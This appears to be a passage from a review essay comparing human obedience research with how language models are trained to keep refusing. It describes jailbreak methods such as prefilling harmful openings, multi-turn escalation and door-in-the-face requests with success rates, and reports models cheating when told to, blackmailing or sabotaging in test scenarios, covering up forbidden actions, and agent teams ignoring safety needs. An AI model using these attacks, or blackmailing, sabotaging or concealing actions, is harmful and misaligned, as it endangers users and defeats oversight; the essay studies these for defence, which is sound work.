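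Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory matters more than motivation for resisting misinformation. People who did better on a quiz about the original lesson also resisted misinformation better, but this might be because attentive people do better at both. The boosters provide firmer evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. In the written-message experiment, a second reading clearly improved memory but not motivation. It was unclear whether it also helped people resist misinformation, so remembering a lesson better doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

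### Phishing tests at work

In all these experiments, people gave only opinions or ratings. Phishing training is a better test of conduct, because employers can see what their staff do on an ordinary working day. Phishing emails are made to look as if they come from a trustworthy sender, to get people to click a link or reveal a password. Many look like instructions from an employer, which makes them a little more relevant to obedience.

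In laboratory studies, training usually helps people pass security quizzes and pick out phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it also helps at work, using an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California. The organisation randomly assigned employees to four training groups and a control group, and sent everyone a fake phishing email each month. Anyone who clicked the link saw a web page explaining the mistake, except in the control group, where they saw only an error message.

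On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. This difference was real but very small compared with the differences between emails. A fake message about their Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of people, while one about a change to the vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%. For the vacation email, the rate was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the trained groups, so training made almost no difference. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

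Ho and colleagues describe two other randomised trials, and neither found that training helped. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. Caputo and colleagues found no reliable difference. Some workplace studies found that people clicked less over time, but they had no untrained group for comparison. Sending a few emails that were easier to spot towards the end could have produced the same improvement, since click rates depend heavily on which email is sent.

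The San Diego training achieved little as a policy, but the result underestimates what a lesson can do for someone who receives it. Employees saw a lesson only if they clicked, and in a typical month about 90% of them did not. When they did click, more than half of the visits to the training pages lasted under ten seconds, and they completed less than a quarter of the lessons.

People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email. But the lesson may not have caused the difference, because careful people are probably more likely to finish a lesson and less likely to click anyway. People who completed more of the non-interactive lessons were more likely to click later.

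Inattention is a less convincing explanation for the failure of the organisation's annual security course, because the course was compulsory and included short quizzes. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The organisation did not assign the dates at random, but they depended mainly on when each employee had joined and last taken the course, so a large benefit would have been hard to miss.

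In the advertising studies, people resisted false authorities most strongly after learning that they had been fooled. A phishing lesson begins by telling people that they have been fooled, so we might expect better results. But the news may either make people want to learn or just make them close the page, whereas a researcher in a laboratory can keep participants there for the explanation.

A reminder might work as well as training. In a smaller study, Lain and colleagues found that people who received training did no better than those who were only emailed a warning of consequences if they failed again. But in the video experiment, a warning alone had almost no effect. This may be because a threat of consequences at work is more personal than a general warning about misinformation.

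We also can't tell from the San Diego trial whether training improved employees' judgement, because the organisation counted clicks only on fake emails. Some trained employees may have clicked on fewer links of every kind, including ones they needed for their work.

### Does knowing about Milgram make people less obedient?

Millions of students have learned about Milgram's experiments, and many of their teachers presumably hope the lesson will make students less obedient. The psychologist Kenneth Gergen argued in 1973 that people who learn about a psychological principle can stop acting as it predicts. Psychologists call this an enlightenment effect.

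Blass (1999) tested Gergen's claim indirectly by comparing obedience experiments from 1963 to 1985. If knowledge of Milgram's work had spread and made people more defiant, obedience should have fallen over those years. But the correlation between the order in which the studies appeared and their obedience rates was practically zero (0.002). This is fairly weak evidence against the claim, because the studies took place in several countries and we don't know how many participants had heard of Milgram.

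Blass also describes two unpublished direct tests. In 1978, Brant ran a shock experiment with 44 college students whose courses had covered obedience research, and only four refused to take part. But he didn't check whether they had done the reading or attended the lectures. The students could also choose how strong the shocks were, which gave them less reason to refuse.

Shelton's 1982 experiment was a much better test of whether a warning protects people. She had 24 people read a detailed summary of Milgram's study and answer questions about it, so she knew they had taken it in. She then asked them to act as the experimenter in a similar study, supervising a teacher who gave increasingly strong shocks to a learner. She told them that the learner was a confederate, but not that the teacher was one too. As the shocks increased, the teacher became anxious and angry, complained of stomach pains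 and begged to stop. Twenty-two of the 24 participants kept ordering the teacher to continue, up to 450 volts.

Blass thinks the participants failed to see that they were obeying Shelton just as the teacher was obeying them. They knew the learner was acting, so they may have overlooked the harm they were doing to the teacher. The summary of Milgram's experiment could also have made them more obedient, because it described a respected scientist in their role who kept giving orders to distressed people. Shelton's result shows that reading about Milgram doesn't reliably make people refuse. But the study had no similar group who hadn't read about him, so we can't tell whether reading made participants slightly less obedient, more obedient or neither.

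Several participants in obedience experiments later said that the experience had helped them stand up to authority, but nobody tested whether it had. One man, who had taken part in a similar study at the University of Minnesota in 1967, wrote to Milgram that he found it easier to recognise and avoid places where authority matters a lot, such as the military, than to defy authority once he was inside them. Many women from the Canadian programme also protected themselves by leaving early. If the Minnesota participant is right, lessons about Milgram may help people decide which jobs to turn down more than they help them refuse an order at work.

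## How are language models trained to keep refusing?

Inoculation prepares people for a strong attack by exposing them to a weakened one. Developers who want a language model to keep refusing usually look for inputs that already make it fail, then train it to respond correctly to them. Researchers call this adversarial training, and much of the theory behind it comes from work on programs that label pictures.

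### Find the worst case, then train on it

In the 2010s, researchers found that they could make such a program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the defence as two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is the attacker's, who wants the change that does the most damage. The outer problem is the developer's, who adjusts the program so that even the worst change does little damage. Their formula is:

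min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label and θ is the program's adjustable numbers. The attacker adds a change δ from an allowed set S, such as all changes that alter each pixel by at most a small amount. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the program's answer is. Ordinary training leaves out the "max" and reduces the loss on the unaltered pictures.

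Suppose two programs score pictures to decide whether they show a cat. In one picture of a cat, ear shape measures 2.0 and fur texture measures 0.5. Program A's score is the ear measurement, and program B's score is five times the fur measurement. Both label a picture "cat" if its score is above zero. The loss is ln(1 + e^−score), which is small when a cat gets a high score. An attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.6.

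| Program | Score, unchanged picture | Loss | Score after the worst change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ears) | 2.0 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| B (fur) | 2.5 | 0.08 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Ordinary training would favour program B, which has the lower loss on the unchanged picture. Adversarial training would favour A, because the attacker can push only B into the wrong answer.

The worst change is easy to find here because the attacker only has to lower the measurement that the program uses by the full 0.6. Mądry and colleagues write this kind of step as *x* + ε · sgn(∇L), which means moving each measurement by the maximum amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. In a real network the best direction keeps changing, so they took many small steps and repeated the search from different starting points. The searches ended at similar losses, which suggested that this method was unlikely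 to find a much worse change. Training alternates between attacking the pictures and adjusting the program.

Their best program for reading handwritten digits was still right more than 89% of the time against the strongest attacks they tried. For small colour photographs, the figure was only 46%.

If the loss in the formula is low for every change in S, no allowed attack can succeed. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, which is a serious problem with language.

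### Pairing requests with refusals

Nobody can list every way of asking for something harmful, because people can reword a request, put it in a story or spread it over a long conversation. Developers therefore can't search every possible request for the worst case, and have to rely on attacks that someone has already found.

In the simplest method, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, making those refusals more likely. In preference training, each request comes with a safe reply and a harmful reply, and the developer makes the safe one more likely relative to the harmful one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

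Testers (red-teamers) then look for requests that still get harmful answers. Developers add these to the training data with safe replies and train the model again. Each round is a rough version of the two-part problem, with the testers working on the inner part and the developers on the outer. According to *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), repeated rounds have made models refuse very reliably when users make harmful requests directly. But defences tuned to known attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

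### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Language models produce text in tokens (words or parts of words), and each token depends on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

Researchers gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from Meta that anyone can download, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without refusal training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". This is because text that begins with an apology rarely goes on to give harmful instructions. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by changing how its replies begin.

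The weakness shows when a reply already contains the start of a harmful answer. The trained model went on to produce harmful text 42.1% of the time when the reply contained the first five tokens of such an answer, and 57.0% of the time when it contained the first 40.

The chance of a harmful answer is the chance that the reply opens by complying, multiplied by the chance that it continues harmfully after such an opening. If these are 1% and 90%, the overall chance is 0.9%, so the model will do well in ordinary tests. But if anything makes the reply open by complying, the chance of a harmful answer rises to 90%.

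Qi and colleagues explain why ordinary training does little about the second part. People who write example replies don't start helping with something harmful and then refuse halfway through. When a model learns from its own replies, nearly all of them open with a refusal, so training rarely penalises what the model would write after a different opening.

To fix this, the researchers deliberately wrote 256 unnatural "recovery examples", each with a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. One reply gets partway into "Step 1" before it switches to "I cannot fulfill your request." Half the time they left out the harmful beginning, and otherwise they included a random number of tokens from it, between 1 and 100. They also trained the model on harmless requests, paired with the answers it already gave, so that it would stay useful.

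After this training, the model continued a harmful answer in only 2.8% of cases when given five tokens of it, and in 4.5% when given 40. It also did better against attacks that the training examples did not imitate. An automated search for wording that defeats refusals succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. Its ordinary answers were almost as good as before, beating those of an older model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But retraining the model on harmful material could still remove its refusals.

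*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting training examples in a planned order suppressed unsafe text more strongly than standard preference training did, by a factor of 2.7 between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal activity become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, although they show up mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. A model may therefore have the information it needs to stop a harmful reply while it is still writing it.

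### Why are later replies weaker?

Recovery examples extend refusal further into a single reply, but they don't show a model what to do in its sixth reply to a user who keeps asking after being refused. Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that most safety training uses single requests. Later in a conversation, the model's input also includes the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies.

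According to *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), two models can do equally well on every individual request in the training data, yet one may be safe throughout a conversation and the other unsafe in every reply. Results on the training data can't distinguish the two models because the data contain no conversations.

One reason models fail later in a conversation is that every message in a multi-turn attack can look harmless, so a model that has learned to refuse harmful messages may not refuse any of them.

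The model's own replies are another possible cause. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, so a run of cooperative answers may make the next one more likely to be cooperative. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) suggest this explanation in *SafeMT*, and also suggest that safety rules lose their influence as a conversation grows. They have some evidence for the second idea. They trained a separate program to work out what the user wanted and remind the model of the relevant rules, and nearly all the models they tried it on became safer. But a reminder might help whatever the cause was.

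A longer conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply has the same chance *p* of being unsafe, regardless of earlier replies, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *T* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at 5%, that is 40% over ten replies and 92% over fifty. A study that counts a conversation as a failure if any reply is unsafe will therefore find a higher failure rate in longer conversations, even if the model's refusal doesn't weaken. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare early replies with later ones.

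### How much do refusals weaken?

Salmani and Lewis made this comparison in September 2026 with three models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from Meta and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it from Google. Each conversation started with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. Another program, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

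The researchers measure a conversation's depth by counting messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. In one run with Llama and the medical request, the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by depth 11. The table gives averages over many runs.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
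|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These are rates for single replies, so extra chances to fail can't explain the decline. Harsher user messages probably can't either, because Llama Guard rated the user's messages as less harmful later on, while the model's replies kept getting worse. But a user can pursue a harmful aim with a polite follow-up question, so the rating may miss some of the pressure.

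The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures include models that had already given in. They measure how often late replies were safe, not how long a model went before its first unsafe reply. With only two requests and one automated judge, the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the decline was large and appeared in all six combinations.

Larger commercial models have a similar problem, even without a determined attacker. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 invented medical conversations. In each one, the user described a serious illness, said they intended to treat themselves and asked for guidance about medication. Two follow-up messages rephrased much the same request. The researchers fixed all three messages in advance, so the user never adjusted to the model's replies.

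Across the eight models, 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies were unsafe. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | First replies that were unsafe | Safe starts that later turned unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 48.5% |
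| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 96.2% |

A safe first reply did not reliably predict safe later replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini, but it almost never stayed safe to the end of the conversation.

An automated judge labelled the replies. Two physicians checked 400 of the conversations and agreed with the judge on 94.3% of replies. The judge was slightly too lenient. By the judge's labels, 54.7% of the conversations in this sample that started safely turned unsafe, compared with 60.1% by the physicians' labels.

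The standard was strict, however. A reply counted as unsafe if it confirmed which medicine doctors would normally use, even if it also told the user to get urgent help. Some people would call that reply useful. The improvement between the second and third replies suggests that conversation length isn't the only factor. After a safe first reply, between 21.5% and 79.9% of second replies were unsafe, depending on the kind of follow-up question.

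Other tests also found that models gave less safe answers later in a conversation. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which covers medical ethics in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 for the first reply to 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. Zhu and colleagues tested 17 older models that handle both pictures and text, including GPT-4o, which gave harmful answers to 15% of single requests and 51% of requests in eight-turn conversations. The researchers used other models to write the conversations and edited out refusals, so the test measured how models respond after a history of cooperation.

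OpenAI described the same weakness in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most*, which says that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes to help the model notice risks that emerge gradually.

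### Training on whole conversations

If models fail in later replies because their training covers only the first, the obvious solution is to train them on longer conversations. Ma and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on the same data, so the differences in the results come from the methods.

Half of the researchers' training conversations led up to a harmful request, and the other half were ordinary. They matched the two halves in length and form because a model could otherwise have learned to refuse any long conversation.

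In their own method, the model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then commits to a decision, such as "comply" or "refuse", and then writes its reply. Training rewards only the final turn, where the harmful request arrives. One version of the reward checks whether the decision was right for that conversation, and the other uses a separate model to judge the reply.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of figures is the average over five sets of attacks, and the second is the result for the set that people wrote by hand.

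| Training | Safe replies, average | Safe replies, attacks written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.9% | 38.0% |
| Preference pairs | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Examples of good replies | 75.9% | 55.1% |
| Best existing method (X-Boundary) | 86.3% | 52.0% |
| Decision first, rule checks the decision | 90.4% | 58.5% |
| Decision first, judge checks the reply | 92.9% | 71.1% |

Training the model on good replies to whole conversations raised the average by 16 points. Training it to make an assessment and a decision before replying added about another 16 points. Asking for the assessment and decision without any training achieved much less, with an average between 60% and 66%.

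The decision seems to matter more than the assessment. Without the decision step, the trained model was less safe against human attackers' messages than the original model, even though it still assessed what the user wanted. Rewarding every turn also made the model less safe, because the early turns are easy and dilute what the model learns from the last one.

These results are limited because the researchers replayed attacks from a script, so no attacker could respond to what the model said. Attacks written by people still succeeded 29% of the time in the best result. The trained models also refused 20 to 22% of harmless requests on one test, up from 10%.

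The same approach can work for models that handle pictures. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes training on conversations of one to ten turns. In one example, both the original and the trained model responded safely when the user made a request in a single message. When the user split the request over four messages, the original model ended up giving unsafe instructions, while the trained one kept refusing to give the harmful details and suggested safer alternatives.

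### TRACE

Whole-conversation training depends on which conversations developers think to include. TRACE, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, is meant to strengthen later refusals without using any conversations. Each of its 400 training examples contains one harmful request, a safe reply and a harmful reply.

Ordinary preference training treats each reply as a whole, whereas TRACE gives more weight to the parts of the safe reply that lead to refusal. It finds these parts by comparing the original model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. Each token's score, *r*, is the logarithm of its probability in the original model minus the logarithm of its probability in the copy. A word such as "cannot" should score highly when it is used to refuse, because the copy rarely refuses.

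An early word may matter because of what follows it, so TRACE passes part of each token's credit back to the token before it. A token's total credit is *G* = *r* + λ*G*′, where *G*′ is the next token's total credit and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The table uses invented scores for the reply "I cannot help", with λ set to 0.5.

| Token | Its own score (*r*) | Total credit (*G*) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.3 |
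| cannot | 2.0 | 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2 |
| help | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Of the three words "I", "cannot" and "help", "I" has the lowest score on its own. When credit is passed back from later words to earlier ones, "I" ranks above "help" because it leads to "cannot". Training then puts more weight on the tokens with the most credit.

TRACE picks out particular tokens in the harmful reply and tries to make less likely both those tokens and the words the model would probably use instead. It also discourages abrupt changes to the model, to protect its other abilities.

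Li and colleagues tested TRACE on five downloadable models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B, Qwen-3.5-27B and Qwen-3.6-27B. They used seven multi-turn attacks and compared TRACE with seven other training methods. TRACE had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. Its average rate was 28.98%, compared with 51.88% for the best alternative on each model. Scores on two general tests, one of academic knowledge and one of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell by at most 1.23 points.

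Passing credit back accounts for much of the gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE's average attack success rate was 27.14%. It rose to 43.55% when each token received only its own score, and to 50.37% when this weighting was removed. Passing back too much credit also raised the rate, to 40.26% when λ was 0.9.

The other seven methods show how little training on single requests can do for later replies. On Llama, five of them made the model more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, though by less than two points. On Qwen-3.6-27B, all seven did, raising the average attack success rate from 47% to between 55% and 59%.

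So why should TRACE's single requests help in a conversation? Li and colleagues' answer is that different conversations can lead to similar harmful answers. If training suppresses the answer strongly enough, some of that effect should survive when the request arrives in another way. They prove a limit on the trained model's risk:

risk ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

B is the risk the original model would pose in the situations the trained model meets. ρ is the share of B that comes from situations resembling the training examples. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed harmful text within those examples, and ε allows for differences between an example and a real conversation. L is any new risk that training creates elsewhere.

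If ρ is 0.8, Δ is 2, ε is 0.5 and L is zero, the risk is at most 49% of B. If ε is 1 instead, the limit rises to B, so the formula guarantees no improvement. The proof therefore shows how single requests could be enough, but in practice that depends on how closely real attacks resemble the training examples.

The tests of TRACE are better evidence that models can be trained to keep refusing. Five of the seven attacks adjusted to the model's replies, which makes them more demanding than the scripts that Ma and colleagues replayed. But the tests used existing attacks, not ones designed to exploit weaknesses in TRACE.

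Many attacks also work against models trained with TRACE. The strongest of the seven tested succeeded 53.96% of the time on average, and 76.73% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B. TRACE raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for safe requests from 5.48% to 17.23%. When Li and colleagues replayed attacks written by people against that model, 22.76% got harmful answers, close to the 29% of such attacks that succeeded against the best of Ma and colleagues' conversation-trained models. The two teams used different judges and counted success differently, so these figures don't show which method is better.

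## Do the things that help people refuse also help language models?

Some of the conditions that help people refuse have rough counterparts in language models. A model may have refused earlier in the conversation, work alongside other models, or have learned why an action is wrong. But if one of these helps both people and models refuse, it may do so for different reasons. Someone who has refused once may find the next awkward conversation less frightening, while a model that has refused once may just be continuing the pattern of the earlier text.

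### The same dishonest instructions

Most comparisons use quite different experiments for people and models, but Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave both the same instructions. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report die rolls on their behalf. Higher reported numbers earned the writer more money, and some writers told the agent to cheat as much as possible. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus by following them, and to OpenAI's GPT-4. In a second experiment, the agent declared the writer's income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax.

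People and GPT-4 nearly always followed honest instructions. The table shows how often they followed fully dishonest ones, using figures from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

| Task | People who cheated as asked | GPT-4 cheated as asked |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income | 26% | 61% |

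GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also usually cheated when asked. The gap between people and models remained when the researchers swapped the instructions, giving people those meant for machines and machines those meant for people, so differences in how people write to machines don't explain it. All four models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Köbis and colleagues think that people are reluctant to cheat because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that machines have no such reluctance. This is plausible, but a difference in behaviour can't establish it, because misreporting a die roll for a few cents may not have resembled anything these models had learned to refuse.

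The experiment also made disobedience unusually easy for people. In the die-roll task, 58% did not cheat when asked to, whereas only 21% refused in the control condition of the writing task. Nobody supervised the die-roll participants in person, and they could disobey by quietly reporting the true numbers. They didn't have to tell anyone no, so this wasn't refusal in the strict sense. If an experimenter in the room had told them to go on, people might have cheated nearly as often as the models.

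Both people and GPT-4 cheated less on taxes than on die rolls, perhaps because evading the tax took money from a charity, which is more obviously wrong. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the tax task made the models more cautious because it invoked well-known ethical norms. We don't know whether the harm to the charity affected people and models in the same way.

The researchers also added one of three messages against cheating. The first said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third flatly prohibited misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 usually stopped cheating whichever message it received. The other three models usually stopped only when the prohibition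 came at the end of the user's message.

General appeals to morality did little to stop three of the four models from cheating, and brief moral reminders have only a small effect on people too. But a model that stops because a message forbids cheating is following another instruction, whereas Milgram's refusers had no instruction to stop and had to defy the only authority in the room.

### Earlier refusals

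In Palermo, students who had just refused a dishonest professor were twice as likely as others to refuse the experimenter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that refusals left in a conversation can likewise strengthen a model's later refusals.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites two studies in which attacks succeeded less often after a refusal. Singhania and colleagues found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations where the model's first reply was a refusal. Much of that gap may come from the requests, since a model that refuses a request at once would probably refuse it later anyway. (The same problem arises with Milgram's early refusers.) Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by adding made-up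 examples of refusals to the model's input, which also made attacks less successful.

Jordan's own experiments show that an earlier refusal can have the opposite effect. They test the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone asks for too much, gets turned down, and then asks for what they really wanted. In the original 1975 field experiment on people, 50% agreed to a request after refusing a larger one, compared with 17% of those who heard only the smaller request. Later reviews of many such studies found a reliable but much weaker effect.

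Jordan gave nine models 60 requests, each for an opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserved a particular criticism. The larger version of each request asked the model to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct, and say that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. In another condition, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. The table shows how often each model gave the opinion.

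| Model | Asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
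| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The models nearly always refused the larger request. Four of them then agreed to the smaller one more often than when asked directly, and the last three in the table agreed less often. Practice at refusing probably didn't make those three more cautious, because answering a harmless question first reduced their compliance at least as much.

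The Palermo experiment is closer to another of Jordan's conditions, in which the model first refused a request on an unrelated topic. Five models then gave the opinion less often, as we would expect from the students' behaviour, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 gave it more often. (The paper gives the largest drop as 30.5 points, for Haiku 4.5, which must be a mistake because Haiku agreed only 29.8% of the time to begin with.) Jordan didn't test what happens when the model first answers an unrelated question, so the drop might come from the change of subject instead of the refusal.

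In the research on people that Jordan reviews, the door-in-the-face effect depends on the same person making both requests. It reverses when somebody else makes the second request, unless the first person is still there. This fits the Palermo result, because the professor had left before the experimenter came in. An attacker usually talks to a model as the same user throughout, so he can present each smaller request as a concession.

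Jordan suggests that models try to stay consistent with what they have already refused. A model that has declined to call a ranking objectively correct can still give an opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has declined to write harmful instructions can't consistently write a shorter version of them. Jordan also tested refused requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became reliably more compliant with these after a larger request, and Opus 5 complied 13 points less often.

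Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also used consistency to explain why their students kept refusing, so the mechanism may be partly the same in people and models. But neither experiment tested that explanation directly. Jordan's main requests were fairly harmless, so the results show little about how a model responds to a dangerous one.

A firm refusal at the start may not protect a model for long either. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested 14 models on requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose, with simulated users who kept the conversation going. They report that the conversations became similarly harmful however cautious the model was at first.

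### Character and reasons

People with a strong moral identity behave only slightly better than others on average. Developers can try to give a model the equivalent by training it to have a particular character, then test whether its behaviour changes.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested Claude in fictional scenarios where it could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios only reduced this to 15%.

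The researchers then produced better examples by giving Claude extra instructions about ethics, which they removed before training. In these examples, Claude explained more fully what would be wrong with the harmful action, and training on them reduced the rate to 3%. A much smaller set of examples worked at least as well, reducing the rate to about 1%. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so Claude never had to choose what to do itself.

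The advice examples also carried over better to other situations, and the model trained on them did best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained an earlier commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like those in the blackmail test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but this result did not predict how it would behave in unfamiliar situations, where it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5.

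Reasons may be only part of the explanation. The best set of extra instructions also told Claude to be open, follow rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the examples probably differed in what Claude recommended as well as in how much it explained. The quality of the advice also mattered a lot. Claude normally rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training.

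Good moral judgement predicts people's behaviour only weakly, so it is surprising that training on moral explanations changed Claude so much. This may be because a model's explanation and action are both text, and the explanation often comes first. A person can argue well for stopping and then press the next switch, but a model that has just written that blackmail betrays its principles is unlikely to go on to write the blackmail message.

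Another result looks more like an effect of moral identity. In the research-sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was then acting out what it had learned from science fiction about AI rather than the character they had trained. In a separate experiment, they reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. But even after such training, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, as a person might if they could describe good character but didn't have it.

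This is better evidence that character matters than any we have for people, because nobody can randomly assign people a moral identity. But nobody in these scenarios orders Claude to blackmail anyone, so they test something closer to resisting temptation than to refusing an order. Claude might respond differently if someone in charge kept insisting.

Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is less optimistic about such training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both accounts can be right, because the training with reasons that Kutasov and colleagues tested carried over better than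 training on cases like the test, but may still fail in many other situations.

### Colleagues and responsibility

Seeing two companions rebel led most people to refuse. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied how models behave in groups, but they didn't plant a member who refused to go on.

In one task, the models had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the models had to choose between missing cases and overspending. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

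With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for two weaker models.

A group chat helped Mythos and Opus 4.7 somewhat. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The best solution was to name one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Teams set up this way did about as well as a single agent.

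Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists use to explain why bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

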